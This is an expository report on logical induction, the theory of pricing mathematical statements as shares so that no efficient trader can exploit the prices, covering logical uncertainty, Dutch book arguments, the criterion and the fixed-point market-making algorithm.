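# Logical induction as a formal theory of uncertainty about computations

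## Why does ordinary probability theory fail for a computation whose code is known?

Logical induction is a mathematical theory of how a reasoner with limited time to think should assign probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about what a computer program will output. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, presented the theory in *Logical Induction* (2016). They treat the probability of a statement as the price of a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true, and they require that no fast trading program be able to earn unlimited profit from those prices at limited risk. They also give an algorithm that produces such prices, though it is far too slow to use. The theory addresses a problem that writers on probability have known about since at least 1950, which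 is that the ordinary laws of probability do not allow uncertainty about the result of a calculation that nobody has finished.

### One machine, two kinds of doubt

Garrabrant and colleagues consider a computer with one input wire and one output wire, running a program that the observer knows. The observer can still be unsure of the output because the input is hidden, for example if it is the result of a coin toss the observer didn't see. This is empirical uncertainty, and the observer can't resolve it by thinking, because someone has to look at the coin. The observer can also be unsure when nothing is hidden, for example if the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd and the observer hasn't worked it out. This is logical uncertainty, which is doubt about a fact that known axioms or known code already determine, so more thinking could remove it.

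A laptop can compute the 87,653rd digit of π in well under a second, so someone unsure of that digit may just not have bothered to compute it. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, asks instead for the 10^100th digit, which as far as he knows nobody has the computing power to find. Most people would assign a probability of about one in ten to each possible value, even though nothing about this digit is random and mathematicians have never proved that all digits appear equally often in π.

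Another of Yuan's examples is estimating how likely a large number N is to be prime. Before anyone tests N for divisors, a reasonable estimate is 1/ln N, which comes from the prime number theorem. For a number near 10^100, that is about 0.43 percent. On noticing that N is odd, one should double the estimate to 0.87 percent, and ruling out 3 as a divisor raises it to 1.3 percent. The estimate changed because of arithmetic alone, since N stayed the same and nobody observed anything new about the world.

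In slides for a talk on *Logical Induction*, Critch compares the two kinds of uncertainty and gives rough figures for how three probabilities should change as a reasoner thinks about them for longer.

| Claim | After one minute | After one day | With unlimited time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ten-sided die shows 7 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The same, given a snapshot | 10% | 15% | 16% |
| The 10th digit of √10 is 7 | 10% | 1% | 0% |

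The zero at the bottom right is correct because √10 begins 3.1622776601, so the tenth digit is not a 7 whether or not one counts the leading 3. The middle row is harder for standard theory to handle. The snapshot provides all the evidence at the start, yet the figure climbs for a day because working out what a picture implies takes computation. Most doubt in practice is mixed in this way. A weather forecaster, for example, is unsure both about the state of the atmosphere and about what follows from it under the equations.

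### Why a coherent reasoner already knows the digit

A statement is a sentence in a formal language that a machine can process. Axioms are the statements a reasoner takes for granted. For the whole numbers, the usual choice is Peano arithmetic, a list of basic facts about counting, adding and multiplying. A proof is a finite chain of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. If a program halts, one can turn the step-by-step record of its run into a proof of its output. So the axioms imply the output of every program that halts, even if nobody has run it.

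The laws of probability apply to statements as well as to events such as coin tosses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* lists three laws: no statement has a probability below 0, every logical truth has probability 1, and if two statements cannot both be true, the probability that either is true is the sum of their probabilities. Probabilities are coherent when they obey these laws over all the logically consistent ways the statements could be true or false.

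Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, and suppose φ is true. The following argument expands a shorter one by Garrabrant and colleagues.

1. Since φ is true and a finite calculation checks it, a proof of φ from the axioms exists, even if nobody has written it down.
2. If φ follows from the axioms, then so does "if 1+1=2, then φ", because a conditional holds whenever its second half does.
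3. Whenever A implies B, there are two incompatible ways for B to be true: along with A, or without A. The first has probability P(A), so P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A), and therefore P(A) ≤ P(B).
4. Put "1+1=2" for A and φ for B. Then φ must be at least as probable as 1+1=2, which has probability 1.

If the digit is not a 7, the same steps give probability 1 to "not φ" and 0 to φ. A coherent reasoner must therefore assign φ whichever of 0 and 1 is correct, so the sensible-looking 10 percent is incoherent. This holds even if the reasoner has not found a proof, because the four steps require only that one exists.

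The laws of probability require a reasoner who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic to be certain of every digit of π, even though the second law covers only truths of pure logic and a digit of π is a fact of arithmetic. A proof of φ uses finitely many axioms, which can be joined into one long statement C. Then "if C, then φ" is a truth of pure logic, so P(φ) is at least P(C). A reasoner who is certain of each axiom has P(C) = 1, so P(φ) = 1 as well.

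Logical omniscience is the idealization that a reasoner knows every consequence of what it knows. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test*, find it in almost all formal theories of intelligence. No actual reasoner is logically omniscient, and the shorter paper on logical induction, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), takes its title from this limitation.

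A coherent reasoner can be unsure of arithmetical statements that its axioms can't settle, but not of those that a longer calculation would settle, which is where doubt is needed. Yuan explains this with a theorem that he believes is Gaifman's. A model of a set of axioms is a mathematical structure in which all of them hold, and Peano arithmetic has many different models. If a reasoner is certain of the axioms, its coherent probability P(φ) is the chance that φ holds in a model drawn at random from some distribution. An undecidable statement is one that the axioms neither prove nor refute, such as the statement that Peano arithmetic is free of contradictions. It holds in some models and fails in others, so it can have any probability between 0 and 1. A reasoner who comes to believe such a statement can update in the ordinary way, by ruling out the models where it fails. But a provable statement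 holds in every model, so its probability must be 1. The 87,653rd digit of π is the same in every model, so a coherent reasoner must be certain of it even before calculating it.

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, is not at fault, as the philosopher of mathematics David Corfield shows in the discussion under Yuan's post. In his example, someone has worked out a formula for the curved surface area of a cone with its tip cut off and is 50 percent sure of it. A friend points out that when the height is set to zero, the formula gives the known area of a flat ring. Suppose there was a 10 percent chance that the formula was wrong and would pass this check anyway. The probability of its passing was then 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, and Bayes' rule raises confidence in the formula to 0.5/0.6, or about 83 percent. A careful student ought to reason this way, but a coherent reasoner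 cannot, because it is a theorem that the formula passes the check. The coherent reasoner already gave that theorem probability 1 before the friend mentioned it, so learning it changes nothing.

A closely related problem in the philosophy of science is the problem of old evidence. Astronomers knew about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein developed general relativity, yet they still counted it as strong support for the theory. They had learned a logical fact, that the new theory implied the old observation. Garrabrant and colleagues report that Garber and Jeffrey both suspected in 1983 that solving the problem of logical omniscience would help with this problem too.

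### The bookmaker who knows one more theorem

Coherence is a demanding requirement, and the standard defence of it is a betting argument that goes back to Frank Ramsey (1931) and Bruno de Finetti (1937). The argument treats a person's probability for a statement as the price at which she would either buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. Suppose she puts 60 percent on rain tomorrow and 60 percent on no rain. A bookmaker can sell her both tickets for a total of $1.20. Exactly one ticket pays out, so she loses 20 cents whatever the weather. A set of bets like this, each acceptable at the person's own stated odds but together certain to lose her money, is called a Dutch book.

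The same kind of argument supports the law that caused the trouble above. Suppose A implies B, and she prices a ticket on A at 50 cents and a ticket on B at 30. The bookmaker sells her an A ticket, buys a B ticket from her, and keeps the 20-cent difference. If A comes true, so does B, and the two payouts cancel. If only B comes true, she owes him another dollar. She loses at least 20 cents in every case. Coherent prices are those that allow no set of bets that guarantees a loss, which is a good reason to want them.

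Suppose the bookmaker, who has calculated the digit, offers her bets on φ. She has not calculated it and prices the ticket at 10 cents. If the digit is a 7, he buys a ticket from her for 10 cents and collects a dollar. If it is anything else, he sells her one for 10 cents and never has to pay out. She loses either way, and would at any price strictly between $0 and $1. Garrabrant and colleagues note that Eells (1990) found the classical constraint implausibly strong because a bookmaker needs only one logical fact that the other party lacks to run a Dutch book in de Finetti's sense.

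A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses the bettor money in every possible case, and the classical argument counts a case as possible if it is logically consistent. A bookmaker who has peeked at a coin can win money, but he has no Dutch book, because the same bets would have lost if the coin had landed the other way. The digit that a known program outputs has only one possible value, because every other value contradicts the axioms. A bookmaker who has computed the digit therefore has a Dutch book against someone who bets on it as if other values were possible. A person who has not done the calculation cannot tell which values are logically consistent.

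The betting argument is therefore too strict. By its standard, anyone who doesn't know every mathematical truth is irrational. A person who assigns 10 percent to a particular value for a digit of π is in the same position as one who assigns 60 percent to rain and 60 percent to no rain, even though only the second could have been expected to notice her mistake. Hacking (1967) and Eells both called for a weaker constraint. Garrabrant and colleagues eventually obtained one by limiting how much computation the bookmaker may use.

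### What earlier writers proposed

I. J. Good seems to have been the first to state the problem, in 1950. He saw that a reasoner needs logical omniscience to have probabilities that are coherent and also follow Bayes' theorem, and he proposed a weaker version of coherence for reasoners with limits. Ian Hacking proposed another in 1967. In such proposals, the rule P(A) ≤ P(B) applies only once the reasoner has proved that A implies B. This removes the paradox and permits a probability of 10 percent for an uncalculated digit, but it also permits 97 percent. A reasoner needs these probabilities only before the proof arrives, when they suspect a connection but cannot yet show it. Garrabrant and colleagues' main complaint about the whole approach is that it leaves open what the probabilities should be during that period.

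Leonard Savage, also writing in 1967, wanted probability theory to account for the effort of thinking, so that nobody would have to spend an hour computing for a ten-cent bet. He also held that when a reasoner knows nothing relevant to a particular claim, its probability should match the rate at which similar claims are true. For the digit of π, this gives 10 percent and rules out 97 percent. However, Savage gave only formal requirements, not a procedure for meeting them.

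In 1964, Haim Gaifman defined what it means for probabilities over the sentences of a formal language to be coherent, and his definition is still used. He also required that a reasoner's probability for a universal claim approach 1 as it checks more and more cases and each one holds. Both conditions describe a reasoner with unlimited time. Forty years later, in a paper on reasoning under limited resources, Gaifman sketched a way to assign probabilities to statements of arithmetic. Marcus Hutter and colleagues extended his 1964 work in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012). They turned a list of desired properties for such probabilities into technical requirements and showed that probabilities meeting all of them exist. Sawin and Demski proved in 2013 that no program can compute these probabilities or even converge to them over time.

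Abram Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) describes a scheme that a program can at least approach. Sentences are drawn at random, short ones more often than long ones, and each is added to a growing list unless it contradicts what is already there. Continued forever, this produces a complete and consistent theory. The probability of a statement is the chance that it ends up in the theory. No program can decide in general whether a list of sentences contains a contradiction, but it can search for one for longer and longer and revise its estimates when it finds one. The estimates eventually converge to coherent values, though they need not be coherent along the way.

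Participants in a MIRI workshop then found a simple test on which the scheme does badly, described in *Results from MIRI's December Workshop*. Suppose a reasoner learns that some property Q holds for exactly 90 percent of the numbers from 1 to 10^100, and then considers one of these numbers chosen arbitrarily, say by multiplying a gigantic tower of sevens by π and keeping the last hundred digits of the whole part. Without other information, the reasoner should assign probability 0.9 to this number having Q, but Demski's scheme assigns about 0.5. This is probably because "this number has Q" and "this number lacks Q" are about equally long, so they are about equally likely to be drawn first, and the 90 percent figure doesn't affect the draw. Jeremy Hahn, writing up the discussion, listed agreement with known frequencies among the conditions for a good starting distribution, called it subtle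 and difficult to formalize, and noted that Demski's and Hutter's proposals both fail it. A variant of Demski's scheme in the blog series *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* draws random programs instead of random sentences.

By this point, some methods for assigning probabilities to logical statements converged to good probabilities but gave poor ones along the way, and the rules proposed for those intermediate probabilities allowed almost any assignment.

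### What a solution was expected to do

Without an agreed solution, writers on the subject mostly compared lists of what a good one would do. Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen such requirements from the literature, though no single method can meet them all. The following requirements matter most for unfinished computations.

1. It should be computable. Some program has to produce the probabilities, which already excludes the proposal of Hutter and colleagues.
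2. It should become coherent. Nobody can ask for this on the first day, but the values that the probabilities approach over unlimited time should obey the laws of probability.
3. It should outpace proof, giving high probability to statements that will turn out to be provable well before anyone proves them. A program that says 50 percent until a proof or a refutation turns up gets every finished calculation right in the end, and it is useless. Likewise, once a reasoner sees that a program cannot output both 0 and 1 on the same input, its probabilities for those two outputs should add up to no more than 1, even with the program still running.
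4. It should be calibrated. Of the statements to which it gives 30 percent, about 30 percent should be true. If 80 percent of them are, its figures are not worth much.
5. It should use frequencies where it knows nothing better. A remote digit of π is a 7 with probability of about 10 percent, unless there is some quick way to predict the digits.
6. It should avoid dogmatism, meaning that it should keep 0 and 1 for statements that someone has refuted or proved. Under Bayes' rule no evidence can shift a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so a premature certainty would be permanent.
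7. It should run efficiently enough for people to use it. Garrabrant and colleagues say openly that their own algorithm does not.

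## What does the logical induction criterion require?

Garrabrant and colleagues designed their theory to meet only two of the seventeen requirements. A program must be able to compute the probabilities, and nobody should be able to run a Dutch book against the reasoner in practice. They then proved that ten of the other requirements follow from these two. The logical induction criterion defines "in practice" exactly. A sequence of daily price lists meets the criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits those prices relative to a given deductive process.

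### Price lists and published theorems

Garrabrant and colleagues define a pricing as a computable function P that gives every statement of a formal language a rational number between 0 and 1. If P(φ) = 0.75, anyone may buy or sell shares in φ at 75 cents each, where a share pays one dollar if φ is true. A market is a computable sequence of pricings P₁, P₂, …, and Pₙ(φ) is the reasoner's probability for φ on day n. This definition allows markets with unreasonable prices, such as one that charges 90 cents for both φ and "not φ", or one that changes every price arbitrarily each day, and the logical induction criterion is what rules them out.

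"Logical Induction" represents a reasoner's beliefs as a large spreadsheet with a row for each statement and a column for each day, which she fills in one column at a time. The spreadsheet separates what she already believes from what she could work out with more effort. Most people know that 1+1+1+1 is even, but they have to count the ones in a much longer sum. The cell for "this sum is even" might hold a probability of 0.5 the day before she counts and 1 the day after.

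The deductive process is the source of proved facts. It is a computable sequence of finite sets of statements D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₃ ⊆ …, where Dₙ contains everything published up to day n. It resembles an official database to which mathematicians submit machine-checked proofs and from which nothing is withdrawn. In the standard example, Dₙ is the set of all theorems of Peano arithmetic provable in at most n characters, so a theorem whose shortest proof has a million characters appears on day 1,000,000. Every theorem appears eventually, and a good reasoner should price it near $1 long before it appears.

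### Which cases are still open

Whether a set of bets is safe depends on which cases could still turn out to be true. Garrabrant and colleagues allow more cases than the classical argument does, and they rule some out as proofs come in.

"Logical Induction" defines a world as any assignment of "true" or "false" to every statement of the language. On day n, a world W is propositionally consistent with Dₙ if every statement in Dₙ is true in W and the truth values follow the rules for "and", "or", "not" and "if". For example, "φ and ψ" must be true in W exactly when φ and ψ both are. The paper calls a valuation of someone's holdings in such a world plausible, and this report also calls the worlds themselves plausible.

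These tests depend only on how statements are built from smaller ones. An equation, or a claim that begins "there is a number such that", counts as a single unit, which can be true or false until the published theorems settle it. At the start, for example, some plausible worlds make the 87,653rd digit of π a 7, some make it a 3, and some make it both, because "the digit is 7" and "the digit is 3" are separate units that no rule about "and" or "not" connects. Once the process publishes a theorem that the digit can't be both, the worlds that make it both are ruled out. Once it publishes the digit itself, all the remaining worlds agree on it.

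The tests are this weak because a program has to be able to apply them. A program can check whether truth values for finitely many statements are compatible with a finite list of published theorems by trying the possible combinations, but no program can check in general whether truth values contradict the axioms of arithmetic. The weakness does no harm in the long run, because if the process eventually publishes every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the worlds that are never ruled out are exactly those consistent with Peano arithmetic.

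### What a trader can do

Suppose that φ costs 40 cents and ψ costs 30 cents, and someone buys three shares of φ and sells two of ψ. The purchase costs $1.20 and the sale brings in 60 cents, so the net cost is 60 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues write the whole transaction as

−0.6 + 3φ − 2ψ.

An expression like this, a number plus multiples of statements, is called an affine combination. Replacing each true statement with 1 and each false one with 0 gives the transaction's value in a given world. It is worth $2.40 if only φ is true, $0.40 if both are true, −$0.60 if neither is, and −$2.60 if only ψ is.

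A trading strategy for day n has the same form, except that the numbers of shares may depend on the prices:

T = ξ₁·(φ₁ − Pₙ(φ₁)) + … + ξₖ·(φₖ − Pₙ(φₖ)).

Each bracket means "buy one share at today's price", and ξ is the number of shares, with a negative number for a sale. Every order is worth zero at the market's own prices, so a trader gains only if a statement turns out to be worth more or less than its price. Each ξ is a formula that combines rational numbers and the prices up to day n. It may use addition, multiplication, the larger of two quantities, and division in the restricted form 1/max(1, x), which never divides by zero. For example, max(0, P₆(φ) − P₇(ψ)) equals 0.3 if φ cost 50 cents on day 6 and ψ cost 20 cents on day 7.

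"Logical Induction" gives the example of a trader that compares the prices of φ and "not not φ", which have the same truth value in every plausible world. The trader buys the cheaper one and sells the other, and the number of shares it trades equals the price difference in dollars. If φ costs 40 cents and "not not φ" costs 50, it buys a tenth of a share of φ for 4 cents and sells a tenth of a share of "not not φ" for 5 cents. The two holdings cancel, which leaves a profit of 1 cent. The trader doesn't need to know what φ means. It can contribute by correcting a single kind of inconsistency, whereas most methods that combine the advice of many experts require each expert to predict the facts.

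In another of the paper's examples, "1+1=2" costs 90 cents, "1+1≠2" costs 5 cents, and Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, costs 98 cents. A trader buys four shares of the first, sells three of the second and sells one of the third, for a net cost of $2.47. Once the deductive process has settled the first two statements but not the conjecture, the four shares are worth $4 and the trader owes nothing on the three it sold. The trader therefore makes $1.53 if Goldbach's conjecture is false and 53 cents if it is true.

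A trader is a sequence of strategies T₁, T₂, T₃, ..., one for each day. It is efficiently computable if some program, given n, writes out Tₙ in time polynomial in n. This limit grows with n, so the trader can spend more time on later days analysing old prices or searching for proofs. The program writes Tₙ before day n's prices are known, as a formula that responds to those prices.

### When a trader exploits the market

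After n days a trader's holdings are the sum T₁ + … + Tₙ, with the actual prices filled in. Each plausible world gives a value for these holdings, and that value is one plausible assessment of the trader's net worth. Now collect all such assessments, over all days and all worlds that were plausible at the time:

{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n = 1, 2, 3, …, and W is propositionally consistent with Dₙ }.

The trader exploits the market if this set is bounded below but not above. This means that its losses never exceed some fixed sum in any plausible world on any day, while its gains have no upper limit.

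Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a market that always prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents and a trader that buys one share every day. Suppose, for example, that the deductive process publishes "1+1=2" on day 100.

| Day | Spent so far | Lowest plausible net worth | Highest plausible net worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.50 | −$0.50 | $0.50 |
| 99 | $49.50 | −$49.50 | $49.50 |
| 100 | $50 | $50 | $50 |
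| 1,000 | $500 | $500 | $500 |

Through day 99, 1+1=2 is false in some plausible worlds, and the shares are worthless in those worlds. From day 100, every share is worth $1 in every remaining world, and the trader gains 50 cents a day for as long as the market keeps the price at 50 cents. The trader never risks more than $49.50 and its gains have no limit, so it exploits the market. If the market had raised the price to $1 on day 1,000, the trader's gains would have stopped at about $500, and it would not have exploited the market.

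### Why net worth counts and not cash

We could have measured the profit in that example in cash, by imagining that someone must pay $1 for each share once the deductive process publishes the statement. This doesn't work for undecidable statements. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but doesn't prove either statement alone. (It can't refute either one, because refuting one would prove the other.) A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in all, so its holdings are −5 + 10φ + 10ψ.

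| Case | Value of the shares | Net worth | Still plausible once "φ or ψ" is published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both false | $0 | −$5 | No |
| Only φ true | $10 | $5 | Yes |
| Only ψ true | $10 | $5 | Yes |
| Both true | $20 | $15 | Yes, unless a theorem rules it out |

Before the proof of "φ or ψ" appears, the trader might lose its $5. Afterwards, its shares are worth at least $10 in every remaining case, so it is at least $5 ahead, even though neither φ nor ψ will ever be proved and no share will ever pay out. If the market keeps these prices and the trader keeps buying, the trader exploits the market. The criterion therefore requires the prices of φ and ψ to reflect that at least one of them must be true.

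A rule that counted only cash would miss this, and it would also push prices to the wrong values. Suppose a trader sells one share of an undecidable statement every day at 20 cents. It never has to pay anything, because the process never publishes the statement, so its cash grows without limit. Only a price of zero prevents this, and the same argument drives the price of the statement's negation to zero as well. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) describes the same fault, observing that a market paying out on proof would only predict whether a statement is provable. According to the paper, using propositionally consistent worlds lets unprovable statements keep prices above zero and makes the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. Under the net-worth rule, the daily seller owes $1 per share in every world where the statement is true. Those worlds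 stay plausible forever, so the seller's possible losses keep growing and it doesn't exploit the market.

### Why losses must have a limit

If exploiting a market required only unlimited gains, every market could be exploited. Suppose φ is an undecidable statement, and one trader buys a share of it every day while another sells one. On day i, the buyer gains 1 − Pᵢ(φ) dollars in worlds where φ is true, and the seller gains Pᵢ(φ) dollars in worlds where φ is false. Both kinds of world stay plausible, and the two gains add up to $1 a day, so at least one trader's total gains must grow without limit whatever the prices are. The definition avoids this problem by also requiring that the trader's losses be limited. At a steady price of 50 cents, for example, the buyer loses 50 cents a day in worlds where φ is false, and the seller loses the same amount in worlds where φ is true, so neither exploits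 the market.

Forecasting games in probability theory use a similar pair of conditions. In *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008), a bettor called Skeptic must never let his capital go negative, no matter how the other players move, and his side wins if his capital grows without bound.

The limit also disqualifies traders that profit on every round but raise their stakes each time. Suppose the price of φ swings between 40 and 60 cents forever. A trader buys ten shares at 40 cents and sells them at 60, earning $2, then repeats this with 100 shares, then 1,000, then 10,000. While it holds each batch, φ might still be false and the shares worthless, so its lowest plausible net worth is −$4 during the first round, −$38 during the second, −$378 during the third and −$3,778 during the fourth. The trader is disqualified because its possible losses grow without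 bound.

A more careful trader can exploit the same market by never holding more than one share. It risks 40 cents at the start, and each swing adds 20 cents to its winnings. Garrabrant and colleagues use a trader of this kind to prove that the price of each statement converges in any market meeting the criterion.

### Why traders must respond continuously to prices

The formulas for the number of shares can use only continuous operations, so a small enough change in a price can cause only a small change in an order. A rule such as "buy one share if the price is below 50 cents, otherwise sell one" is not allowed, because the order jumps from buying one share to selling one when the price reaches 50 cents.

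Garrabrant and colleagues justify the restriction with a statement about the market itself. Let χ be the statement "the price of χ on day n is below 50 cents". This is an ordinary statement of arithmetic, because Peano arithmetic can express claims about what a program computes and logicians have a standard technique for constructing statements that refer to themselves. Suppose the trader with the jump trades in χ.

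- If the price is 49 cents, χ is true and a share is worth $1. The trader buys one and gains 51 cents.
- If the price is 50 cents, χ is false and a share is worth nothing. The trader sells one and keeps 50 cents.

The same happens at any other price, and the trader always gains at least 50 cents. A market clears at a price where the trader neither buys nor sells, and here no such price exists. With a statement of this kind for each day, the trader could keep gaining forever. It could keep its risk small by waiting for the deductive process to settle each bet before placing the next. If the definition allowed such traders, no market could meet the criterion over a process that publishes the theorems of Peano arithmetic.

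A continuous trader can approximate the same rule without this effect. For example, it might order 100·(0.5 − p) shares at price p, buying or selling at most one share. It then buys a whole share at 49 cents or less, sells a whole share at 51 cents or more, and orders a fraction in between, except at exactly 50 cents, where it orders nothing. The market can therefore set the price at 50 cents and lose nothing to this trader, even though χ is then false and a share of it is worthless. Any continuous order that is positive at one price and negative at another must be zero somewhere between them. *Logical Induction* interprets the condition as meaning that traders see prices only to a finite precision, and argues that something like it is strictly necessary for a market to have accurate beliefs about itself.

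The continuity restriction limits traders little. Many obvious strategies, such as buying at 40 cents and selling at 60, are discontinuous, but replacing each sharp threshold with a ramp makes them continuous. For example, a trader might buy the full amount below 40 cents, buy nothing above 45 cents, and scale its purchases down steadily in between. It still profits each time the price swings from below 40 cents to above 60.

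The idea has a precedent in *Defensive forecasting*, which studies a game where Skeptic announces a continuous rule for how much to bet at each possible forecast before the forecaster chooses a probability. The forecaster can always keep Skeptic's capital from growing. If Skeptic would bet nothing at some probability, the forecaster announces that probability. If Skeptic would bet on the event at every probability, the forecaster announces 1, where such a bet cannot win, and if Skeptic would always bet against it, the forecaster announces 0. The logical induction algorithm relies on a stronger theorem because it has to price many connected statements at once.

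Another way to avoid the circularity is to allow sudden jumps in the bets and let the forecaster choose the forecast partly at random. Vovk's *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) derives this randomized method from the continuous one by smoothing the bets to make them continuous. Logical induction uses the continuous method, so its prices involve no randomness.

### The full criterion compared with the Dutch book condition

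A market satisfies the logical induction criterion relative to a deductive process if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. A trader exploits the market if it has unlimited plausible gains but limited plausible losses. A market that satisfies the criterion is called a logical inductor over that deductive process.

The criterion covers every trader, including those that nobody would know how to find. A trader's program may contain any fixed fact, such as the value of one digit of π or the day after which a certain price stays below 90 cents. "Logical Induction" uses such traders in its proofs, because the criterion concerns only whether an exploiting trader exists.

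Garrabrant and colleagues describe the criterion as a weaker form of the Dutch book condition. It is weaker in three respects.

1. The classical condition considers every possible set of bets. The criterion considers only strategies that a program can write out in polynomial time.
2. The classical condition forbids any certain loss, even of a single cent. The criterion forbids only losses without limit, so on any particular day the prices may be open to a Dutch book.
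3. The classical condition counts a loss as certain if it occurs in every logically consistent case. The criterion uses the worlds that are still plausible on the day, so a fact that only the bookmaker has worked out doesn't yet make his profit certain.

Because of these differences, a reasoner who hasn't worked out the 87,653rd digit of π no longer counts as irrational if she sells a 10-cent ticket on 7 to a bookmaker who knows that the digit is a 7. His net worth is either −10 cents or +90 cents until the deductive process publishes the digit, and 90 cents after that. His profit from this one fact is limited even if he buys a million tickets, which would make him $900,000.

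To exploit her, the bookmaker would need an endless series of mispriced statements and a fast way of telling which are true. Suppose that on each day n the market prices "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 10 cents. A program can compute the nth digit in time polynomial in n, so a trader can buy when the digit is a 7, gaining 90 cents, and sell when it isn't, gaining 10 cents, and the market therefore fails the criterion. Now suppose the statement for day n is about the digit in position 10ⁿ, which on day 100 is the digit Yuan asked about. With known methods, the number of steps needed to compute a digit of π grows at least in proportion to its position, and 10ⁿ grows faster than any polynomial in n. As far as anyone knows, no efficiently computable trader can profit from a price of 10 cents for these digits.

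The criterion is stricter than coherence in one respect. A Dutch book has to win in every case, whereas an exploiting trader needs only limited losses in all plausible worlds and unlimited gains in some of them. Coherent probabilities may give an undecidable statement a probability of exactly 0, since a bet on it isn't certain to win. But if a market's price for the statement falls towards zero, a trader can buy ever more shares while spending less than a dollar in total, and its gains are unlimited in the worlds where the statement is true. A logical inductor therefore can't let the price of an undecidable statement approach zero.

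### Why polynomial time

In their shorter paper, Garrabrant and colleagues call the polynomial limit "not crucial to the definition". They chose it because a trader that runs one polynomial-time routine inside another, or several in turn, still runs in polynomial time, so they can build complicated traders from simple parts in their proofs without leaving the permitted class. The limit has little to do with what is practical, since a program that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps on day n counts as efficient, and on day 10 that is 10¹⁰⁰ steps.

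A stricter limit leaves fewer traders for the market to withstand. Every market that meets the polynomial criterion also meets the stricter one, but so do some markets that ignore more complicated patterns. "Logical Induction" says that a limit of around n² steps would give "dumber" inductors that run faster. The traders in its proof that prices become coherent are within that limit, since they take only about log n steps to write down once the prices have settled. The trader it uses to keep the price of an undecidable statement away from zero takes on the order of n³ log n steps as written, so a limit of n² would exclude it, and proving the same result would require a faster version.

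With a looser limit, the market's prices must respect more patterns, and setting them takes more computation. Some limit is necessary if the market is to remain computable. Suppose the definition allowed any computable trader, however slow. One of them could run the market's own program in advance to compute the price of χ on day n, and from that determine whether χ is true. It would then place a fixed order to buy or sell. The continuity condition wouldn't stop it, because a fixed order doesn't react to prices, and the trader would gain at least 50 cents each time. Any computable market can therefore meet the criterion only against traders that are too slow to compute its prices in advance.

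## How can prices be computed that no efficient trader can exploit?

Garrabrant and colleagues describe a program, LIA, and prove that it meets the logical induction criterion over any deductive process. Every day, a routine called TradingFirm combines many efficient traders into one trading strategy, and a second routine, Budgeter, limits how much each trader can lose. A third, MarketMaker, then finds prices at which the combined strategy gains almost nothing, whichever statements turn out to be true.

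### Prices at which one trader gains nothing

MarketMaker takes as input the day number n, one trading strategy for that day, and the price lists of all earlier days. It returns a price list for day n at which the strategy's trade is worth at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in every world. This bound holds even in worlds that the published theorems have ruled out, so MarketMaker doesn't need the deductive process as an input.

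Since a strategy is a formula, MarketMaker can work out what the trader would order at some prices before setting them. The proof that suitable prices exist uses a rule for adjusting prices. For each statement φ that the strategy trades in, the rule is

new price of φ = max(0, min(1, old price of φ + shares of φ ordered at the old prices)).

Adding a number of shares to a price makes no economic sense, but it moves the price in the right direction, up if the trader is buying and down if it is selling. MarketMaker needs prices that the rule leaves unchanged, called a fixed point. At a fixed point, there are three possibilities for each statement.

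- The trader buys shares. The rule would then raise the price, unless the price is already $1. The trader therefore pays $1 for a share that can never be worth more than $1.
- The trader sells shares. By the same reasoning the price is $0, so the trader receives nothing for a share on which it may owe a dollar.
- The trader does neither, and so can't gain or lose.

The whole trade therefore gains nothing in any world.

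With one statement, a continuous adjustment rule must have a fixed point, a price that it leaves unchanged. Both old and new prices lie between 0 and 1, so the new price can't be lower than an old price of 0 or higher than an old price of 1. Because the new price varies continuously with the old one, the two must be equal somewhere in that range. Defensive forecasting relies on this one-statement case. With m statements, a price list is a point in an m-dimensional cube, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that every continuous function from the cube to itself has a fixed point. The adjustment rule is continuous because the trader's orders vary continuously with prices.

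The many-statement theorem is necessary because an order for one statement can depend on the price of another. For example, the earlier trader that compares φ, at price p, with "not not φ", at price q, orders q − p shares of φ and p − q shares of "not not φ". The rule changes the price of φ to p + (q − p) = q and the price of "not not φ" to p, so it swaps the two prices. The fixed points are exactly the pairs of equal prices. If the prices start at 40 and 50 cents, applying the rule repeatedly swaps them forever, so repeated application isn't a reliable way to find a fixed point.

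### Searching for the prices

MarketMaker tries candidate lists of rational prices one at a time, but a fixed point may not be rational. For example, a trader that orders 0.5 − p² shares at price p buys below √0.5 (about 0.7071) and sells above it, so the only fixed point is irrational. MarketMaker allows the trader a small gain so that it can use rational prices close to a fixed point.

For each candidate, MarketMaker computes what the trade would be worth under every combination of truth values for the statements in the strategy (2ᵐ combinations for m statements). It stops at the first candidate for which no combination gives the trader more than 2⁻ⁿ dollars. Such a candidate always exists because the trade's highest possible value is a continuous function of the prices and is zero or less at a fixed point. This maximum therefore stays below 2⁻ⁿ in some small region around the fixed point,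 and every such region contains rational price lists.

The allowance is 50 cents on day 1, 25 cents on day 2, 12.5 cents on day 3 and so on. These amounts add up to less than $1 over any number of days. If MarketMaker sets the prices every day against one trader, that trader's net worth stays below $1 in every world, so it can't exploit the market.

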